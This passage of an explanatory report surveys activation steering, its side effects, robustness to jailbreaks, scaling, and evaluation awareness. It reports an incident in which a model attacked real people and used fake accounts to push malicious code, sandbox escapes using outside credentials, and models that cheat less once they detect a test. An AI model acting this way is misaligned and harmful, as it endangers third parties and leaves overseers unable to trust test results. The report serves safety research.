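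These experiments showed a small loss of ability. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the average ability score fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and the programming score fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. A version with only supervised fine-tuning scored 34.9% on programming, so the projected training may not have caused most of that drop. Leaving out the projection lowered the mathematics score by about 2.5 points and the programming score by about 1 point.

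The null-space method is less vulnerable to gradual drift than the gradient methods. If an update doesn't affect the activations from the protected examples, each layer passes on the same activations, and the null space stays the same. If the updates to every trained weight were projected exactly, the model's answers to those examples would not change, however long training lasted. In practice, the protection is approximate because the method uses a threshold to decide which directions count as unused. The more serious weakness is that an unfamiliar input may use directions that the protected examples left free.

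### Switching steering on only when needed

Activation steering has side effects partly because it acts on harmless requests too. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues proposed training a model to tolerate steering and using a detector to decide when to apply it.

"Steering Without Side Effects" added steering vectors of random strength to Llama 2 7B as it processed ordinary requests, and trained it to minimize the KL divergence between its steered outputs and the original model's unsteered ones. This could have made steering useless everywhere, but the vectors still affected jailbreaks because jailbreaks were so unlike the training requests. The method therefore depends on the model's tolerance of the vectors not extending to jailbreaks. That tolerance might also not extend to harmless requests in an unfamiliar style, so steering could still degrade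 the responses to them.

Steering that cut the success rate of one difficult attack from 92% to 74% also lowered the original model's conversation score from 6.53 to 4.67 out of 10. The model trained to tolerate steering scored 5.17 at the same attack success rate. With weaker steering it scored 6.43, close to the original model's unsteered score, but the attack still succeeded 88% of the time.

The best detector flagged none of the ordinary test questions and 70% of a set of risky requests, some of which were not clearly harmful. The system steers only flagged requests, so any jailbreak the detector misses goes unsteered.

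Stickland and colleagues tested the safeguard on attack types that they had kept out of training, so their results are evidence of how it handles shifted inputs. That evidence doesn't cover the model's abilities, which they measured on standard questions. The same trained model also kept more of its accuracy when they steered it away from agreeing with users' wrong answers, so its tolerance of steering was not specific to safety vectors.

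A newer method, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, weakens steering when a prompt looks unfamiliar. It scores how far each prompt's activations are from the examples used for steering and compares that score with the scores of a reference set. If the cutoff is the 90th percentile, a prompt at the 95th gets half the strength, and one beyond the whole reference set gets none. This limits side effects on unfamiliar inputs by giving up some or all control over them. That may be a good choice for a vector that sets the tone of an answer, but not for one meant to stop disguised attacks.

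More flexible conditional methods can also overfit, fitting their examples too closely to work well elsewhere. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) raises this concern about AlphaSteer, which learns a different change for each input while trying to leave harmless requests alone. The matrices AlphaSteer learns grow with the square of the activation width. At a width of 4,096, one matrix has about 17 million entries, far more than a few hundred examples can determine.

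### Staying among familiar activations

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) limits how far steering can move the activations, rather than switching steering on or off. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behavior and draws a boundary that contains 95% of them. For each new token, it uses the greatest strength that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary.

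Suppose an activation is a single number, the familiar range runs from 3 to 7, and the steering vector is 1. An activation of 1 gets a strength of 6, and an activation of 6 gets a strength of 1. A fixed strength of 6 would push the second activation to 12, far outside the range. In a real model, the distance also depends on how much activations normally vary in each direction.

The researchers tested six models on free-form answers to three kinds of prompt, and the table shows their average results. The correction score is the share of unwanted answers that steering fixed, and it is negative if steering did more harm than good.

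| Way of setting the strength | Correction score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| From a classifier's score | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Limited to familiar activations | 0.55 | 4.7 |

The new method changed behavior more, and its text was only slightly less natural. The classifier-based method often steered too strongly, and its answers sometimes broke down into repeated fragments. But Vogels and colleagues tested only two fixed steering strengths. On refusal prompts, the weaker one worked about as well as their method and gave lower perplexity, so a carefully tuned fixed strength might close more of the gap.

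They drew the boundary and tested the method on the same kinds of prompt, and they did not compare results across languages or on related safeguards under attack. Keeping activations within a familiar range might not solve the jailbreak problem that Goyal and Daumé found, which partial orthogonalization reduced only slightly. Steering could move a disguised harmful request's activations into the middle of the familiar range for helpful answers, and the model would then write a fluent, harmful reply.

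### Building control into pretraining

An ordinary language model reads its instructions and all other text through the same input, so later text can override an earlier instruction. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a separate control channel from the start of pretraining.

Suppose a model has learned from encyclopedia articles and forum posts. It gives a formal word a probability of 0.9 in an article and 0.1 in a post. If the preceding text makes an article 90% likely, the word's probability is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. A few casual sentences could lower the chance of an article to 20% and the word's probability to 0.26. If the model also receives a separate signal that the text is an article, the word's probability is 0.9 with or without the casual sentences.

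The researchers' main model, Mancelle-3B, has about 3 billion parameters and 844 such signals, which describe the content and style of the next passage. They derived the signals from features in another model's activations. During pretraining, the signals described the passage that actually came next, so the model learned to rely on them. The researchers also spliced together passages from different documents, which made the preceding text a less reliable guide to what came next. The part of the model that writes text can read the control channel but cannot change it. When generating text, the model predicts its own signals for each passage, and a developer steers it by shifting them toward a chosen concept.

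To test robustness, Castillo and colleagues steered models toward 50 concepts and added prompts that opposed the steering. Another model had written these prompts to remove the concept while keeping the answer fluent. The table shows how much of the steering effect remained.

| Model and steering method | Effect kept |
|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, signals from example texts | 92% |
| Mancelle-3B, signals from a one-sentence description | 88% |
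| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a steering instruction | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a list of signals | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3 3B, ordinary prompt | 19% |

Fine-tuning Pythia on steered conversations made its control almost as durable as Mancelle's in this test, so pretraining alone does not explain the large gap between Mancelle and ordinary prompting. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, revealed a greater difference. It removed 2 of the 37 concepts that Mancelle had expressed when steered with example texts, and 21 of the 47 that Pythia had expressed when given a steering instruction.

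A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the separate channel itself helps. The researchers trained a 400-million-parameter version and an ordinary model of about the same size on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks on their inputs, the version with the channel still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, while the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. The advantage disappeared when an attacker could change the model's internal activations, which someone who only types prompts cannot do.

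Mancelle-3B was weaker overall, scoring 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia model, 57.0% for Qwen and 57.6% for SmolLM3. Qwen and SmolLM3 had trained on more than 20 times as much text, so most of their lead probably has nothing to do with steering. Castillo and colleagues attribute Pythia's smaller lead to Mancelle-3B's training text being repeated nearly ten times. They repeated it because computing the signals for enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computing power as pretraining itself.

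This remedy has been tested on shifted inputs more thoroughly than the others here, but the tests measured whether the steering still worked, not its side effects. The steered concepts were mostly matters of content and style, and the tests did not cover whether a steered model became worse at mathematics in another language or easier to jailbreak. Steering that resists hostile text may also resist a user's reasonable request to change course. Developers would have to choose the signals well, because users would find it harder to correct a mistake through the prompt.

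## Does the problem shrink or grow as models become more capable?

Researchers tested most of these remedies on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 400 times as many. Larger models often lose less general ability when developers steer them, but there is little evidence that their safeguards are more robust. More capable models also create two new difficulties because they work for long periods in situations unlike their training and often recognize when they are being tested.

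### Early signs that larger models lose less

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They gave each model a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse on two Python programming tests but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

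The benefits also grew with model size. None of the prompt's 14 example conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the prompt helped larger models choose harmless answers. It also reduced toxicity more in larger models when they were given toxic text to continue. Without the prompt, larger models were more toxic than smaller ones.

A prompt leaves the model unchanged, so these results are little evidence of how much training would hurt performance. Askell and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to predict text without the prompt the way the original models did with it, a method they call context distillation. On LAMBADA, the prompt and the fine-tuning each reduced accuracy slightly, and the loss did not clearly depend on model size. The researchers warned that more intensive training might hurt performance more.

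In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a similar pattern for RLHF. Their smaller models scored lower on many tests after RLHF, while the two largest mostly scored as well or better.

### Newer comparisons across sizes

Later results also mostly show smaller losses of general ability in more capable models. In Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian's tests, strong steering vectors damaged larger models' summaries less, and Fan's detailed JSON form caused almost no loss in the stronger of two Claude models. After training on a thousand stock refusals, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model lost 68% of its accuracy and a related 32-billion-parameter model lost 49%, but these figures come from different studies with different benchmarks. Young's theory also predicts a smaller tax in wider models, but only for a part of the tax that was already tiny.

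Results on safeguards don't show this trend. When Goyal and Daumé steered four models to refuse less, the largest, with 8 billion parameters, lost the most resistance to jailbreaks. But four models from three families, in a narrow range of sizes, are too few to establish the opposite trend. A better test would steer several sizes of one model family with the same data, then compare each model with its unsteered version on ordinary requests, jailbreaks and requests in other languages.

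In companies' own tests, the most capable models sometimes score best on alignment. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models are always harder to align. But the models also differ in their training, and these scores are only useful if the models behave the same way outside the tests.

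### A shrinking range of useful strengths

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) argues that activation steering will become less useful as models improve. A steering vector has to be strong enough to change the behavior and weak enough to leave the model's other abilities intact. Suppose a small model changes its answer at a strength of 2 and starts to write nonsense at 6, so any strength between the two is usable. If a larger model changes its answer only at 8 but still breaks down at 6, it has no usable strength.

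The post's author tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models by trying to make them answer "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. To make the vector, the author used one sentence, "The caracara is a(n) owl/hawk", and subtracted the activations at "hawk" from those at "owl". The author then raised the vector's strength step by step and measured how many answers contained "owl" and how well the model solved five simple Python problems.

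Smaller models were much easier to push into the wrong answer. The larger ones became incoherent before they began to give it. Repeating the test on the three smallest models, with one question about geography and one about planets, again showed a smaller usable range in larger models.

This is weak evidence for a general trend. It comes from three questions, one model family and a single pair of words per vector, whereas Braun found that most behaviors needed about 150 pairs for a stable vector. The test counts uses of the word "owl", so it would also count an answer such as "it is not an owl". The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make a false fact unusually hard to implant. That resistance may be desirable, and it might not apply to steering a model's tone or its readiness to refuse.

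One reader replied that a different method, which steers through the structure of the weights, had shown no clear limit in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The experiment still gives developers a reason to search for the right steering strength again whenever they change models. A setting that worked on a small model may have no usable equivalent on a large one.

### Long tasks lead away from the training examples

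As models become more capable, people also use them more as agents. In a chat, a person reads each answer and writes the next message. An agent's next input depends largely on its own previous actions, so one unusual step can lead to another. If an agent has ten plausible actions at each step, it can take ten billion different paths through the first ten steps, and a training set can include only a tiny share of them.

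The longer a task runs, the more likely an agent is to reach a situation unlike any in its training. If each step has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to such a situation, about 39% of 500-step tasks will include at least one, and the agent may then remain in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a test exercise and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The setting was unusual because the researchers had left internet access on and were testing the model without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts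 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. In the same tests, it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated too. This confusion cannot fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar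 results.

The incident is evidence that intended behavior can fail to transfer to a long task in an odd environment. Nobody ran an unsteered version of Mythos 5 through the same exercise, so we can't tell from this incident whether steering made the model less robust.

### Models that suspect a test

Developers learn how a steered model behaves mainly by testing it. This works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its activations.

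In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its tests of models before release. In 96% of episodes in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Anthropic also found that the model raised the possibility of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did. The company says this makes real-world behavior harder to predict, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being evaluated.

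The 96% figure measures how often the possibility of being in a test came up, not how often the model concluded that it was in one or changed its behavior. Anthropic comes closer to measuring changed behavior in its automated audits, where an investigator examines the model's internal activity in each transcript and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

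A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) estimated the effect in one case. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. When the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the findings very tentative, and this comparison covers only one task.

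In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap between tests and real use. They compared six models' decisions when agents on long tasks met warnings, restrictions or obstacles, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its results, depending on whether the description was correct.

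The two findings may be compatible, because peralice's added line disclosed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. The models also came from different companies. Either way, a test score can be too high or too low, and a developer cannot assume that a model will always look safer when it suspects a test.

### When a test score predicts real behavior

Let *s* be the share of cases in which a model treats its situation as a test. If it misbehaves at a rate *f₁* in those cases and *f₂* in all others, then

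overall rate of misbehavior = s × f₁ + (1 − s) × f₂

Suppose *f₁* is 1% and *f₂* is 10%. If the model treats 96% of test cases as tests, the developer measures a rate of about 1.4%. If it treats only 20% of real cases as tests, the rate in use is 8.2%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 8.2%.

If the model treated 96% of real cases as tests too, the rate in real use would also be 1.4%, and the test would be accurate. Developers can therefore learn little from the share of suspicious episodes in tests unless they also know the share in real use and can estimate how much suspicion changes behavior.

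This uncertainty makes progress hard to interpret. Pogorelec reports that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Better training could explain much of that drop, but so could the newer model being better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum describes a similar disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better after the July incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

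### What to check before relying on a steering method

A steering method that works on every example like those used to build it may still be unreliable in use. If 3,000 representative tests produce no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such inputs is below about 0.1%. But if 5% of real inputs are of kinds the tests left out, the method might fail on all of them, and the overall failure rate could be as high as 5.1%. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower this limit only to about 5.0%. The developer would learn more from a few hundred tests on the kinds of input that were left out.

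Those tests should compare the steered model with its unsteered version across the languages, dialects, tools and input lengths expected in use. They should measure abilities and related safeguards as well as the intended behavior. Developers should keep some test types out of the tuning process entirely, or they may improve only the test score, as Anthropic did with its fictional dilemmas.

Developers also have to run the checks on the final system. After swapping in a larger model, they should search again for a usable steering strength and then rerun the tests for side effects. For an agent, those tests should use complete tasks and the real tools, because single requests cannot show where a long series of actions leads. Some of the tasks should start halfway through a job that has already gone wrong.

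A developer can test whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test by running the same task with and without a line announcing one, and by varying the test's stated purpose. If the results differ greatly, the ordinary score is a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use. Comparing test results with decisions in real use is better still, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference between them. When a model behaves badly in a test because it has reasoned that nothing there is real, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating this as important evidence of an alignment failure rather than dismissing it.

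Developers can also use activation steering to make a model less suspicious during tests. But this changes the model they are testing, and the vector may have side effects. Repeating the test with random vectors of the same length would show how much of any change comes simply from disturbing the activations. If *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* is right, this use of steering could also fail on the most capable models, where developers need it most.

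How much remaining uncertainty is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure could do. A summarizing tool that fails one time in a thousand may still be useful. But if an agent will handle a million tasks and a single failure could be catastrophic, even a one-in-a-million failure rate is too high. Confirming a rate that low would take about three million representative tests without a failure.

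In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani writes that current AIs very probably do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. He thinks that even if this stays true of all future AIs, misbehavior on the remaining inputs carries more than a 10% risk of an existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently pursue unintended goals, though rare failures could make such AIs more likely. These are personal judgments, but both writers consider rare failures a serious concern.

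For high-stakes work, developers therefore need safeguards that still function when steering fails, such as strict limits on what an agent can access and a second system that monitors its actions. Monitoring may become less dependable, however. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.
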